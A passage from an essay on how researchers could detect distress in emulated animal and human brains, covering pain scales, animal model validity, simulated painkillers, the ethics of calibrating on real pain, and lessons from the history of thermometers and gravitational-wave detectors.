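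The scale also has limits. Langford and colleagues tried it with many standard ways of causing pain in mice. The mice's faces changed when the pain lasted minutes or hours, but not when it lasted seconds or after nerve injuries that leave a paw oversensitive for weeks. Either the injured mice felt little pain while nobody touched the paw, or they had stopped showing it. Later researchers found that unhurt mice of different strains have different scores, and that an anaesthetic alone can raise the score in some strains. A scorer therefore has to compare each mouse with unhurt mice of the same strain that have had the same anaesthetic.

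The figure of 97 per cent describes how often scorers are right about living mice, in which the cramps cause the grimace. It cannot be applied to an emulated mouse until someone has shown that the emulation's own affective circuits move its virtual face. An animator can draw narrowed eyes and flattened ears, and a scoring program trained on living mice would probably rate the drawing as a mouse in pain.

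### Monkeys without their mothers

Willner's construct test concerns what produces the behaviour. One of the models Willner took most seriously by this test was the separation of infant monkeys from their mothers, a stress that also affects human children.

van den Berg (2022), in *Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder*, describes where the idea came from. The psychoanalyst John Bowlby had watched young children whom hospitals had separated from their mothers. They first protested, then became withdrawn and inactive, and finally seemed detached when their mothers visited. Harry Harlow's group then took infant rhesus monkeys from their mothers for three weeks. The infants screeched and ran about, then became much less active. When they were reunited with their mothers they clung to them more than before, with no sign of detachment.

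This match is unusually good because the same event sets off a similar sequence of behaviour in two related species, and each stage is fairly easy to interpret. But Willner pointed out that researchers did not agree on how the condition of separated infants relates to depression in adults, or even on whether losing a loved one is an important cause of adult depression. The monkeys may therefore be a good model of separated children but a poor one of depressed adults.

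The two lines of evidence were also less independent than they look. According to van den Berg, Bowlby cited Harlow's monkey research to support his theory of attachment, while Harlow tried to shape that research to support the theory. Modellers could easily do something similar by choosing an emulation's parameters to suit a theory of fear and then citing the emulation as evidence for it.

In a second stress model, from the early 1980s, Katz and colleagues exposed rats to three weeks of varied stress, including electric shocks, cold water and reversed day and night. Normal rats become more active after a burst of noise and bright light, but the stressed rats did not. Daily antidepressants restored the response, but a tranquilliser, a stimulant and several other drugs did not. Willner rated this among the best models available, although tranylcypromine, an effective antidepressant, did not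 restore the response.

The claim that the model shares a cause with depression is reasonable, since depression often follows stress. But the University of Bristol's *Forced swim test case study*, which defends the university's stress research, says that stress also contributes to many other illnesses. Exposing a rat to stress therefore does not show that the rat is depressed rather than, say, anxious or physically ill.

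An emulated rat has one advantage over a living rat used as a model of a person. Its amygdala is copied from a scan of a rat's amygdala, so nobody has to argue about which part corresponds to which. But the copy may not do the same job, because the scan leaves many parameters free. To pass the construct test, an emulation's internal workings must match the original's, and whether they match is what the modeller wanted a test to find out. Anyone who uses an emulated rat to learn about human suffering must also defend the inference from rats to people.

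### The painkillers that worked in animals

Predictive validity looks more promising because it seems to need no theory of the underlying state. If a treatment that relieves people also reduces the marker in animals, and ineffective treatments do not, the marker appears to track the state it is meant to measure.

Pain researchers learned to be careful about this from work on substance P. Nerve fibres that respond to injury release this peptide in the spinal cord, where it acts on a receptor called NK1. In the 1990s, several companies developed drugs that block NK1, as one anti-nausea drug does. The drugs reduced the exaggerated responses of animals with inflamed paws or damaged nerves. The receptor in rats and mice differs slightly from the human one, so researchers also used guinea pigs and gerbils, whose receptors are more like ours.

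The drugs then mostly failed in patients. One early compound gave some relief after dental surgery, but aprepitant, the anti-nausea drug, did not. Aprepitant also failed against the lingering pain of shingles, and a rival drug, lanepitant, failed against arthritis and diabetic nerve pain. Too low a dose probably doesn't explain aprepitant's failures, since brain scans show that it can occupy more than 90 per cent of NK1 receptors. Hill (2000) asked why the drugs failed in the title of a review, *NK1 (substance P) receptor antagonists: why are they not analgesic in humans?* The drugs may have changed how strongly animals reacted to a stimulus without changing how much it hurt, or human pain may depend less on substance P than animal pain does.

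The animal tests had seemed sound because they detected morphine and other established painkillers. The forced swim test, used for antidepressants, has a similar record. It was the only model for which Willner found a significant correlation (0.58) between antidepressants' potency in the test and in patients. NC3Rs accepts that it detects drugs acting on serotonin and noradrenaline, but notes that several drugs that passed it later failed in trials. *Evaluating the Validity of Model Organisms* argues that researchers can confirm predictive validity only once they know how patients responded. A test's success with familiar drugs is weak evidence that it can predict how patients will respond to a drug that works in a new way.

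A drug can also change a marker through an effect unrelated to the condition being modelled. Stimulants shorten floating in the forced swim test because they make animals move more. Willner rejected another test, in which antidepressants increased the effects of amphetamine, because they did so by slowing the liver's breakdown of amphetamine. Clomipramine, an effective antidepressant, reduced floating in mice but not in rats, possibly because the rat liver metabolises it differently. Most emulations would have no liver, so the modeller would have to decide how much of the drug reached the brain.

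### Giving an emulation a painkiller

If an emulated rat squeals, a modeller could give it simulated morphine to see whether the squealing stops. This looks like an outside check on squealing as a sign of pain, since pharmacologists learned what morphine does from people and animals long before the emulation existed.

However, the morphine given to an emulated rat is also simulated. The modeller has to decide which simulated neurons have opioid receptors, how strongly the drug binds to them and how binding affects each neuron. If the modeller makes the drug inhibit the circuit that produces squealing, the squealing will stop whether or not the emulated rat is in distress. The same is true if the modeller adjusts the drug's strength until the squealing stops at the dose that works in living rats.

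The alternative is to measure the drug's effects on individual cells in tissue and put those values into the emulation without adjusting them afterwards, so that nobody decides in advance how the drug will affect squealing. Heart researchers already do something similar. The UK government's strategy describes an initiative that combines laboratory tests on cells with computer models to predict whether a new drug will disturb the heart's rhythm, though nobody has yet fully validated the method. Heart researchers can check their predictions against a patient's recorded heartbeat, but there is no comparable recording of distress.

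The tail-pinch example shows how much it matters how the drug is built. After the emulated rat squealed, there was an 80 per cent probability that it was in distress and a 20 per cent probability that the squeal was a false alarm. The table adds invented probabilities for what happens after the drug is given.

| How the modeller built and tested the drug | Chance of this result if distressed | Chance if a false alarm | Probability of distress after this result |
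|---|---|---|---|
| As a brake on squealing; the squealing stops | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| From measurements of single cells; the squealing stops | 0.9 | 0.6 | 86% |
| From the same measurements; the squealing stops and the rat burrows more | 0.8 | 0.2 | 94% |

In the second row, the squealing often stops even in a false alarm, because morphine acts on the periaqueductal grey, which helps produce the calls. Morphine might therefore also stop a squeal that began there as noise, so the result adds little evidence.

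The third row adds a behaviour that pain reduces. Living rats burrow less when they are in pain and more again when a painkiller works. A drug that only sedated the emulated rat would stop the squealing without making it burrow, and a stimulant might make it burrow without stopping the squealing. Requiring squealing to fall and burrowing to rise rules out some of the irrelevant drug effects that misled users of the forced swim test.

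A failure is harder to interpret. If the squealing continued in the second row, the probability of distress would fall to 50 per cent on these figures. But the squealing might also continue because the modeller left opioid receptors out of an important region, in which case the emulated rat could be in as much pain as before.

Willner's potency requirement is less useful for emulations than it seems, because an emulation might correctly rank fentanyl above morphine, and morphine above codeine, only because the modeller entered how strongly each drug binds to the same receptor. Comparing drugs that act on different targets is a harder test, because their relative effects depend on how the simulated circuits connect those targets.

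The most useful drugs to simulate may be those whose trial results surprised their developers. A modeller who assumed that blocking a pain chemical relieves pain would build an emulated human who felt better after an NK1 blocker, but real patients mostly did not. Suppose instead that the modeller measured where NK1 receptors are and what they do in gerbils and humans, without using the trial results. If the blocker then calmed an emulated gerbil but did nothing for an emulated human with toothache, while ibuprofen helped that human, the modeller's expectations could hardly explain the result. Someone outside the team should set the drug's parameters before the team runs the simulation, since the modellers will know how the trials turned out.

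If an emulated rat never shows a marker of pain, a simulated painkiller can't reduce that marker, so the test has to be changed. The modeller has some reason to suspect that the rat was in pain if it burrows little before simulated morphine and much more afterwards, and the same dose doesn't have this effect on healthy living rats.

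## Whether calibration requires inflicting pain

The mouse grimace scale exists because researchers gave mice cramps and filmed their faces. A modeller who wants an equally well-tested marker for an emulated mouse may have to do something worse, because the marker would probably have to be a pattern of neural activity. This leads to an uncomfortable argument:

1. Researchers can learn a marker's hit rate, which is the share of distressed cases in which it appears, only from cases of real distress.
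2. The most useful markers for an emulation are detailed neural patterns, because its behaviour may be blocked, produced by a trained controller or altered by fitting.
3. Researchers can record such patterns only by putting instruments into the brains of distressed animals.
4. So somebody has to hurt animals before anyone can make emulation research humane.

Sandberg said in a talk reported by Gizmodo that virtual laboratory animals cannot replace real ones until the simulations are accurate, and that making them accurate will probably require experiments on real animals.

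### What each step requires

Calibration does require cases of distress. To estimate a hit rate of around 80 per cent to within 10 percentage points, researchers need about 60 independent cases, and testing more calm animals does not reduce that number. But researchers do not have to cause the distress themselves.

The second step is right about behaviour, since even in people the face is an unreliable guide to feeling. Kunz, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain mechanisms associated with facial encoding of affective states*, describe facial expressions of pain as highly unstable. *Distinct neural temporal architectures encode rapid social expressions*, a study of epilepsy patients, found that facial expressions did not indicate mood consistently across people.

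However, a neural marker can be less detailed than the emulation. A modeller can add up the electrical activity of emulated neurons to estimate what an electrode in the same place would record, then apply a marker calibrated on recordings from real electrodes. This loses information, since different firing patterns can add up to the same signal, but it makes coarse recordings usable.

The third step overlooks people who already have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, and animals that are already ill.

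### People who can rate their pain

Volunteers in pain experiments consent to the pain and can stop it. Caston, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Characterization of spatiotemporal dynamics of binary and graded tonic pain in humans*, applied steady heat to the hands of 20 patients with electrodes in a total of 16 brain regions. Most volunteers, though, are healthy people in scanners, and each point in the image averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. Their pain is also mild and brief, and the brain activity that accompanies it may not be specific to pain. *Brain activity associated with pain in inherited erythromelalgia* notes that other attention-grabbing stimuli activate the same regions, and that the activity also occurs in people born unable to feel pain.

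Patients with implanted electrodes provide recordings of worse pain. In *First-in-human prediction of chronic pain state using intracranial neural biomarkers* (2023), Shirvalkar, Prosky and colleagues followed four people with long-standing nerve pain, three after a stroke and one in a phantom limb. Surgeons had placed electrodes in each person's anterior cingulate cortex and orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, for a trial of brain stimulation. For three to six months, the patients rated their pain several times a day while the implant recorded their brain activity. The researchers split each person's ratings at the median and trained a program to tell high-pain recordings from low-pain ones.

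They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a random high-pain recording above a random low-pain one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The best models for the four people scored 0.67, 0.72, 0.80 and 0.85. They caught between 62 and 84 per cent of the high-pain recordings and wrongly flagged between 18 and 44 per cent of the low-pain ones. These results are much better than chance but poor for an alarm. If an emulation were in distress in 10 of 1,000 runs, a marker with the best of these rates would give about 178 false alarms and 8 correct ones.

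The labels also limit what the program could learn. The patients' average rating was 7.8 out of 10, so most of the "low" recordings came from people in considerable pain. The program learned to distinguish very bad pain from bad pain, but a monitor for an emulation would have to distinguish pain from no pain. Shirvalkar and colleagues add that the program may have detected something that accompanies pain, such as arousal. More encouragingly, two of the patients rated unpleasantness separately, and the anterior cingulate cortex was the best single region for predicting those ratings. Its activity also followed unpleasantness in the hypnosis experiment.

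Some patients have pain that nobody inflicted for research. In *Naturalistic acute pain states decoded from neural and facial dynamics* (2025), Huang, Gopal and colleagues studied 12 people whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. The patients had headaches from the incisions, sore jaws and aching backs, and rated their pain about every two hours. The program for decoding their pain states had an average AUC of 0.70.

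*Decoding Chronic Pain States from Distributed Intracranial Recordings* (Saal, Khambhati and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result, a median of 0.72, in six patients with chronic nerve pain. The signals that predicted pain differed greatly from person to person, so a marker learned from other patients might not work for an emulated person. The best marker would probably come from recordings of the original person made before the scan.

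Patients with brain implants can also provide cases of low mood and fear. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* describes 26 people treated for severe depression. The strength of a slow rhythm deep in the forebrain was associated with their symptoms and tracked passing anxiety.

All these recordings come from people, and each electrode picks up the combined activity of many neurons. The recordings are much more useful for an emulated person than for an emulated mouse.

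### Animals already in pain

Many pets are in pain that no researcher caused. *Effect of analgesic therapy on clinical outcome measures* cites an estimate that up to 20 per cent of adult dogs have osteoarthritis. Lascelles, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *The beneficial role of companion animals in translational pain research*, describe how vets assess such dogs with owner questionnaires, activity monitors and plates that measure how hard each leg presses on the ground. One drug they compare, which blocks a heat-sensing receptor, worked in rodents but failed in dogs and people. They concede there is still little evidence that dogs predict human results better than rodents do. Owners can also bias the measurements, for example by walking a dog more because they think it has had a painkiller.

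Natural disease also varies in severity. Lefort-Holguin, Delsart and colleagues (2026) enrolled 121 cats with osteoarthritis and graded their pain on a scale designed for vets (*Neuro-sensitization in cats with chronic pain and its association to osteoarthritis progression*).

But there are few recordings of dogs' and cats' brains. Lyon, Pochat and colleagues (2024), in *Use of video-electroencephalography as a first-line examination in veterinary neurology*, recorded brain waves from 140 conscious dogs and cats, which shows that clinics can make such recordings, though only with electrodes on the head. Delsart, Castel and colleagues (2026), in *Somatosensory and visual evoked potentials and brainstem auditory evoked responses*, studied the nervous system's electrical responses to stimulation in 20 arthritic cats and 6 healthy ones. According to the review *Translational validity of quantitative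 sensory testing in chronic pain neuro-sensitization*, nobody had used functional brain scans to look for altered pain processing in arthritic animals. Modellers are also much closer to emulating a mouse than a dog or cat.

Laboratory animals also develop osteoarthritis naturally, as Lascelles and colleagues point out. Researchers could fit arthritic mice with miniature microscopes like those Corder's team used and record single neurons in the right species. The surgery would do some harm, but the researchers would not have to cause the disease and could treat its pain afterwards.

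Calibrating on archived recordings requires no new animals. Corder and colleagues' recordings of the mouse amygdala already include responses to heat, cold and pinpricks. A newer set, from *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience* (Kauvar, Richman and colleagues, 2025), allows mice to be compared with people. The researchers blew puffs of air at the eyes of both. Both blinked, then kept their eyes partly closed for a while, and the people called the puffs unpleasant. Under ketamine, a drug that blunts emotion, both species still blinked but closed their eyes less afterwards, and the people noticed the puffs without minding them much.

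The team analysed recordings from implanted electrodes in seven of the people and from thousands of single neurons in the mice. In both species a fast signal spread through the brain and a slower one persisted after it. Ketamine reduced the slower signal but not the fast one. The people could describe the feeling that ketamine removed, which gives some reason to connect the slower signal in mice with unpleasantness. But the puffs were only mildly unpleasant, and ketamine also made the people feel detached from their surroundings and changed their brain rhythms, so the slower signal may reflect more than unpleasantness. Archived recordings also cover only the neurons and conditions that the original team chose.

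Researchers can also study what changes when pain stops. In the epilepsy patients, the output of the program that Huang and colleagues trained changed more when high pain eased than when it continued, and did not change when painkillers brought no reported relief. Researchers could record from arthritic mice before and after giving them an effective painkiller, and give the same drug to healthy mice to identify its other effects. This would not require injuring any mice, and the arthritic ones would end up better off. But mice can't report relief, so researchers would have to infer it from behaviour.

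| Source of cases | How researchers know about the distress | Recording detail | Match to an emulated mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers | Their own ratings | Scans that average over many neurons | Poor |
| Patients with electrodes | Their own ratings | Combined activity at a limited number of sites | Poor |
| Pets with natural disease | Vets' and owners' scores | Mostly electrodes on the head | Poor |
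| Laboratory mice with natural disease | Behaviour and response to painkillers | Single neurons, after surgery | Good |
| Archived mouse recordings | Behaviour, sometimes with parallel human reports | Single neurons in some regions | Good, but only for the conditions recorded |

None of these sources combines a person's own pain ratings with recordings of thousands of single neurons. The argument that researchers must inflict pain is weak for an emulated person. It is stronger for severe pain in an emulated mouse, but researchers would first have to show that arthritic mice and archives are not enough.

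### From mild pain to severe pain

An alarm calibrated on mild pain can detect severe pain without measuring it exactly, as long as its signal does not weaken as pain gets worse. If such an alarm catches 80 per cent of mild cases, it will catch at least 80 per cent of severe ones.

That condition could fail if severe pain involves different circuits, as different kinds of pain can. When Shirvalkar and colleagues applied heat to their four patients, the model trained on chronic pain also worked for heat pain in only one of them. Chronic pain went with changes in brain activity that typically lasted several seconds, mostly in the orbitofrontal cortex. In the two people whose heat pain the researchers could predict, heat pain went with bursts of about half a second and relied more on the anterior cingulate cortex.

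Researchers can check the condition with fewer severe cases than a full calibration needs. If the alarm goes off in each of 10 independent severe cases, its true hit rate for such cases is very probably above 74 per cent. Those cases could come from patients who rate their pain at 9 or 10 while their electrodes are recording.

An alarm of this kind would not show how severe the pain was. Shirvalkar and colleagues' models mostly failed to predict exact intensity ratings, and Huang and colleagues found a median correlation of only 0.29 between predicted and actual scores. Someone deciding whether an experiment on an emulation is worth the distress it causes would want to know how severe that distress is.

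### Calibrating on the emulation itself

Modellers who injured the emulation to avoid using animals would still lack known cases of distress. They could record everything that happens inside it, restart it from the same saved state, and compare runs with and without the injury. But they would know only that they had injured the emulation, not that it was in distress, and repeating the injury would not change this.

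In *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research*, Wolfson (2026) describes the same problem for artificial systems in general, since experiments that would show whether a system can suffer may make it suffer. Wolfson proposes allowing such research while strengthening protections as signs such as distress responses appear. That would help an emulation that could show its distress, but not one whose output was blocked.

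Early emulations may also enter states that no animal study covers. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, an emulation that starts from the averaged scans of thousands of people. Her processing is incoherent at first, and after much adjustment it resembles dreaming or psychosis. Markers calibrated on awake, healthy people might be unreliable for her throughout.

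Modellers can still use the emulation more gently, to check whether a marker calibrated elsewhere also works in it. They could simulate a puff of air to an emulated mouse's eye, look for the fast and slow signals that Kauvar's team found, and see whether simulated ketamine weakens only the slow one. If the emulation showed the same pattern, it would have experienced about as much discomfort as the living mice. The modellers could decide beforehand when to stop.

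### Who may be hurt, and for whose benefit

One defence of painful calibration is that it would only have to be done once. If hurting some mice now gave modellers a reliable way to detect distress, it might protect millions of emulated mice later. Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one* reports a similar argument for emulation research as a whole, that the harm it causes is justified because later experiments could use emulated brains instead of animals.

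The harm would probably recur, though. If researchers needed 60 animals for each of four kinds of distress in each of three species (the four and the three are invented), they would need 720 animals, and a new kind of emulation might need a new calibration. The benefit also depends on the marker working in the emulation, which requires the emulation to be faithful. If there is only a one-in-four chance of that, the expected benefit falls to a quarter, but the animals are hurt either way.

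McKeown (2023), in *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey*, considers whether scientists should deliberately create lab-grown human brain tissue that can suffer, learn what makes suffering possible, and then stay below that threshold. McKeown accepts that this might reduce total suffering but rejects it as unworkable, because tissue complex enough to help patients may be complex enough to suffer, and some research needs to put the tissue under stress. McKeown would instead continue the research and accept the risk of suffering for the sake of human patients. For emulations, this approach would mean running them without a tested way to detect distress, so any distress could go unnoticed throughout the research.

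Most animal research follows the three Rs. Savulescu summarises them in *The Six Principles, Philosophy, and Applying Human Ethics to Animals* as replacing sentient animals where possible, reducing their number to what the statistics require, and refining methods so that they suffer less. Researchers who followed these rules during calibration would use patients and archived data before any new animals, record many mild episodes from each animal, and relieve the pain quickly. *Multi‐Channel Neural Interface for Neural Recording and Neuromodulation* describes a system for rats with chronic pain that detects a likely pain signal in two brain regions and immediately stimulates a third as treatment. A similar system could shorten each episode once researchers had recorded it.

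The three Rs reduce the harm of an experiment but don't settle whether its purpose justifies that harm. Savulescu reports that the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and David DeGrazia wanted to go further because the rules lack general moral principles. *The Interests of Digital Minds* notes that in the United Kingdom, every project that experiments on living vertebrates or cephalopods needs a licence. That requirement does not cover a researcher who hurts an emulated mouse.

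Others hold that it is wrong to hurt animals for someone else's benefit, however large the benefit. The philosopher Tom Regan argued that animals with lives of their own have a right not to be used merely as a means. On this view, researchers may record from consenting patients, and perhaps from sick animals they are treating, but may not injure healthy mice to protect emulations. It would also rule out injuring emulated mice for the same purpose, if they can suffer. Someone who rejects this view still has to explain why mice should bear the pain when people can consent to it and describe it. McKeown, who puts human welfare first, admits that the charge of speciesism is hard to refute completely.

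The last option is not to build any system whose distress people can't read without causing new harm. Wolfson cites two proposals of this kind for artificial systems. Eric Schwitzgebel recommends not creating systems whose consciousness is uncertain, and Thomas Metzinger wants a moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at or risks creating artificial consciousness. Bradley and Saad similarly favour delay until developers have resolved the ethical problems. Wolfson objects that such systems may emerge unintentionally and that competition will undermine restraint. The first objection is weak for emulations, because scanning and rebuilding a brain is a deliberate act, but the second applies to them as much as to other systems.

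Delay would also do harm, because scientists would go on using living animals in experiments that emulations might have replaced. The best-labelled recordings come from people, so an emulated person might qualify under the rule before an emulated mouse, although creating a person would raise far more serious moral problems. To start with mice and keep to the rule, researchers would have to find out how much they can learn from arthritic mice and existing recordings, and they could begin that work before anyone builds the emulation.

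## Breaking the circle by iteration and triangulation

Patients with electrodes, arthritic mice and archived recordings can all supply markers of distress. These markers are imperfect, and none is much use in an emulation until someone has shown that the emulation works like a brain. Physicists have faced similar circularity. In one case they escaped it by using crude thermometers to build better ones. In another they argued for years about whether a new kind of detector worked.

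### Weber's detectors

Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space produced by violent cosmic events. Six other experiments found nothing. To decide who was right, physicists needed to know which detectors worked. But a good detector was one that registered the waves if they existed, so nobody could identify the good detectors without first knowing whether the waves existed. This is the experimenters' regress. Collins (2018), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, argues that it arises because nobody can fully write down the skill of experimenting. The only reliable way to check that an experiment was done properly is therefore to look at its result.

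The regress does not arise when everyone agrees what success looks like. Collins described a scientist who struggled to build a copy of a powerful laser. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Collins accepted that there was never any doubt about when the laser worked, because a working one could vaporise concrete.

Allan Franklin, a historian and philosopher of physics, thinks physicists had good reasons for rejecting Weber's result too, and replied to Collins in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1999). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), which Franklin co-wrote, sets out the evidence. Weber's critics sent acoustic pulses of known energy into their detectors and found them in the data. Weber could not detect such pulses, and neither could the critics when they used his analysis method. The critics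 also exchanged data and programs, and confirmed one another's results. Weber admitted that a programming error had produced false matches between his two detectors, and he had reported matches between recordings made four hours apart.

Collins answers that one can always dispute whether a test pulse resembles a gravitational wave, and that Weber could have held out longer by refusing to accept the test. Franklin concedes that the case was unusual, because in most experiments the test signal is clearly adequate. *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* (2022) finds common ground between them and treats the dispute as both social and evidential.

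Franklin's method works for emulations when the test signal resembles the real one. A command to the emulated larynx is the same kind of event whether an experimenter or the midbrain sends it. But artificially induced activity in the affective circuits may not resemble pain, and no obvious result shows that a distress marker works, in the way that vaporised concrete shows that a laser works.

Physicists later made their tests harder by secretly inserting fake signals into the detectors that succeeded Weber's, for their colleagues to practise finding. A rival emulation team could similarly take ten copies of an emulated brainstem, cut the route to the larynx in some of them without saying which, and see whether the modellers noticed. Collins found that physicists still had to agree on what the fake signals meant, because their analysis rested on assumptions that no calculation could prove.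 But the brainstem test would at least expose a team that could not find a real fault.

### How thermometers corrected the hand

In The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, Chang, a philosopher and historian of science, explains why he got stuck on the question of how anyone knows that a thermometer is right. To check that mercury expands evenly as it warms, one would plot its volume against the true temperature, which requires a thermometer one already trusts. One could instead rely on a theory of how liquids expand, but testing the theory also requires a thermometer.

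Investigators first judged hot and cold by touch. They then filled glass tubes with liquid and saw that the liquid rose when things felt warmer. Such a device is called a thermoscope because it shows changes in warmth but has no numerical scale. People trusted it because it usually agreed with what they felt.

People then began to use the thermoscope to correct their sense of warmth. If someone puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then moves both to a lukewarm bucket, the water feels cold to one hand and warm to the other. A thermoscope gives one reading for the whole bucket. People still relied on their sense of warmth in ordinary cases, but they came to trust the thermoscope where the two disagreed. Chang calls this the principle of respect. A new standard has to agree with the old one well enough to be trusted, but it may overrule the old one in particular cases.

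To add numbers, instrument makers needed fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of notes on Chang's 2004 book of that name, lists early candidates including melting butter, the heat of blood and the cellars of the Paris Observatory. A thermoscope could help test these, since its liquid should return to the same mark each time. Even boiling water proved unreliable. Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive out the dissolved air, and the water then boiled at 112 °C. But ordinary water in ordinary vessels boiled at nearly the same temperature each time, and the temperature of the steam above it was steadier still.

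Thermometers that agreed at freezing and boiling disagreed in between. Where mercury showed 50 degrees, alcohol showed 44 and water 26. De Luc tried to find out which liquid was most accurate by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating the resulting temperature. When the calculation gave 40 degrees, mercury showed 38.6 and alcohol 33.7, so he preferred mercury. But he had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree of warming, which the chemist John Dalton disputed.

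In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers without relying on a theory of heat. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another, since a thing cannot have two temperatures at once. NYU's notes give his results. When an air thermometer showed 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass showed 354 and one made of crystal showed 360.5. Two air thermometers filled with air at different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other up to 340 degrees, so Regnault chose air for high temperatures. He had used mercury thermometers in his apparatus, but only to measure the temperature of a small amount of air in thin tubes, where their errors hardly mattered.

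Regnault's test could not show that air thermometers were right, because instruments of one type could agree perfectly and all be wrong. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* reports Chang's view that no final proof was available and that investigators eventually had to judge the agreement good enough to build on.

Chang calls the whole process epistemic iteration. Investigators start from an imperfect measure, use it to learn something, and then use what they learned to correct the measure. If this goes well, the corrections become smaller. The process can also fail to make progress, in which case investigators have to choose a new starting point.

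### From temperature to consciousness

Consciousness researchers face a circularity closer to the one about distress. They often flash a picture briefly and ask volunteers whether they saw it. Sceptics object that nobody can check the answers, because every other sign of consciousness was validated against people's reports.

Michel, in *Calibration in Consciousness Science*, replies that the history of the thermometer shows how one inaccurate measure can help to improve another. One such measure is volunteers' accuracy at identifying pictures. If someone presses a button each time a large picture of a squirrel appears for three seconds, their accuracy is good evidence that they saw it. But accuracy misleads in blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the visual cortex correctly guess features of objects they say they cannot see. Michel thinks people can usually tell whether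 they are conscious of something. So a way of collecting reports deserves more trust than accuracy alone if it agrees with accuracy in easy cases and fits what people can tell about themselves in hard ones.

Researchers can also study how a measure goes wrong. Michel describes an experiment by Fleming and Dolan (2010), in which volunteers bet on whether they had identified a stimulus correctly. A high bet was supposed to show that they had seen it. Fleming and Dolan calculated how an ideal gambler and someone who especially dislikes losing would each bet. The volunteers bet like the second, so a low bet did not always mean that they had seen nothing. Other researchers then designed versions of the task in which nobody could lose money.

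Michel does not claim that anyone has finished calibrating a measure of consciousness. Mckilliam (2025), in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, agrees with Michel's conclusion but finds two gaps in the argument. In the bucket example, the two hands give conflicting readings, so a person can tell that something is wrong without a thermometer. The reports of patients with blindsight conflict only with their behaviour, which people treat as a sign of consciousness because it usually goes with reports. It is unclear why behaviour should overrule reports if people trust it because of its link to them. If reports and behaviour are instead independent evidence, choosing between them may be arbitrary.

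Mckilliam's solution is to ask what best explains all the evidence together. For example, some people report having no mental images. Researchers have found that their skin responds less to frightening stories and their pupils do not react when they try to imagine something bright. If someone lacked these responses but insisted that they had vivid images, and no fault in the tests could explain the discrepancy, the best explanation might be that they were mistaken.

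An emulation would allow a test closer to the two hands in the bucket. Testers could save an emulated person's state, ask "Are you in pain?", then restore that state and ask "Are you comfortable?" If the person said yes to both, at least one answer would be wrong about the moment before the question, because the person's state was identical both times. Nobody can do this with a living patient, who has always changed by the time of the second question. The test would reveal only inconsistent answers, so a person with a settled false belief would pass.

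### Six stages for an emulated mouse

A modeller who wanted to use iteration to find a marker of pain in an emulated mouse could proceed in stages.

1. **Human reports.** People's ratings of ordinary pain and relief play the part that the feeling of warmth played for thermometers. They are often wrong in detail but seldom wrong about whether a burn hurts.
2. **Human neural recordings.** Researchers look for brain activity that follows the ratings. The most useful activity would also change when a drug makes a stimulus less unpleasant but leaves it just as noticeable.
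3. **Animal measures.** They look for corresponding activity in living mice, and check it against what the mice will give up to escape and whether painkillers reduce it.
4. **Emulated parts with known answers.** Modellers reconstruct a small piece of the brain, such as part of the amygdala, and compare its responses with recordings that someone has withheld from them. They also reconstruct artificial tissue whose properties its makers know exactly.
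5. **Whole emulations.** Modellers predict the effects of interventions that they kept out of the fitting, then carry them out. If they silence the amygdala cells that Corder's team silenced in living mice, the emulated mouse's behaviour should change in the same way.
6. **Revision.** Modellers use any disagreement to correct the earlier stages, including the marker itself.

The early stages test the marker without an emulation, and the fourth tests the emulation's parts without relying on the marker. So when the marker and the whole emulation come together, each already has some support that does not depend on the other. That support is incomplete because the step from people to mice is doubtful. Michel criticises this step in a newer paper, *Consciousness Doesn't Do That*. In *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, Eric Schwitzgebel writes that Michel's paper convincingly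 challenges arguments such as the claim that animals must be conscious because they can do a kind of learning that goes with consciousness in people.

Suppose the marker appears while an emulated mouse is chasing a cricket and showing no other sign of pain. Either the emulation is faulty or the marker also responds to excitement. To find out which, the modellers can record from living mice as they hunt. If the marker does not appear in them, the modellers should look for a fault in the emulation, starting with the parts they tested least. If it does appear, researchers can go back to patients with electrodes, record them during an exciting film and ask whether anything hurts. If the marker appears in patients who feel no pain, researchers would have to narrow it or drop it. Without anyone hurting a mouse, the emulation would then have helped to correct the measure used to judge it, much as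 the thermoscope helped to correct judgements of temperature made by touch.

Some attempts will fail. If brain signals of pain vary as much between people in general as they did between the patients Saal's team studied, the second stage will not produce a marker that works for everyone.

### The Brain Emulation Challenge

The Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit organisation that promotes brain emulation, is building a tool for the fourth stage. The foundation's *Brain Emulation Challenge* explains the reasoning. Researchers do not completely know the structure and function of any brain, so they have no correct answer against which to check a working model built from a brain scan.

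The foundation therefore makes its own brain tissue in software. A program grows virtual neurons, connects them into a circuit that does something specific, and produces simulated electron microscope images of it. Contestants receive the data but not the circuit, which they have to reconstruct. The organisers then score how closely the reconstruction's structure, activity over time and behaviour match the original. The circuits become more complicated with each level, so a failure shows which new feature caused the problem. The organisers modelled the contest on ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled pictures that allowed researchers to compare image-recognition programs on equal terms.

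In December 2025, the Carboncopies Foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (2025) stated that nobody had a validated working model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons. It considers validation a bigger obstacle than collecting data, whereas *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names data as the main obstacle. The disagreement matters less for distress, where both validation and data are lacking.

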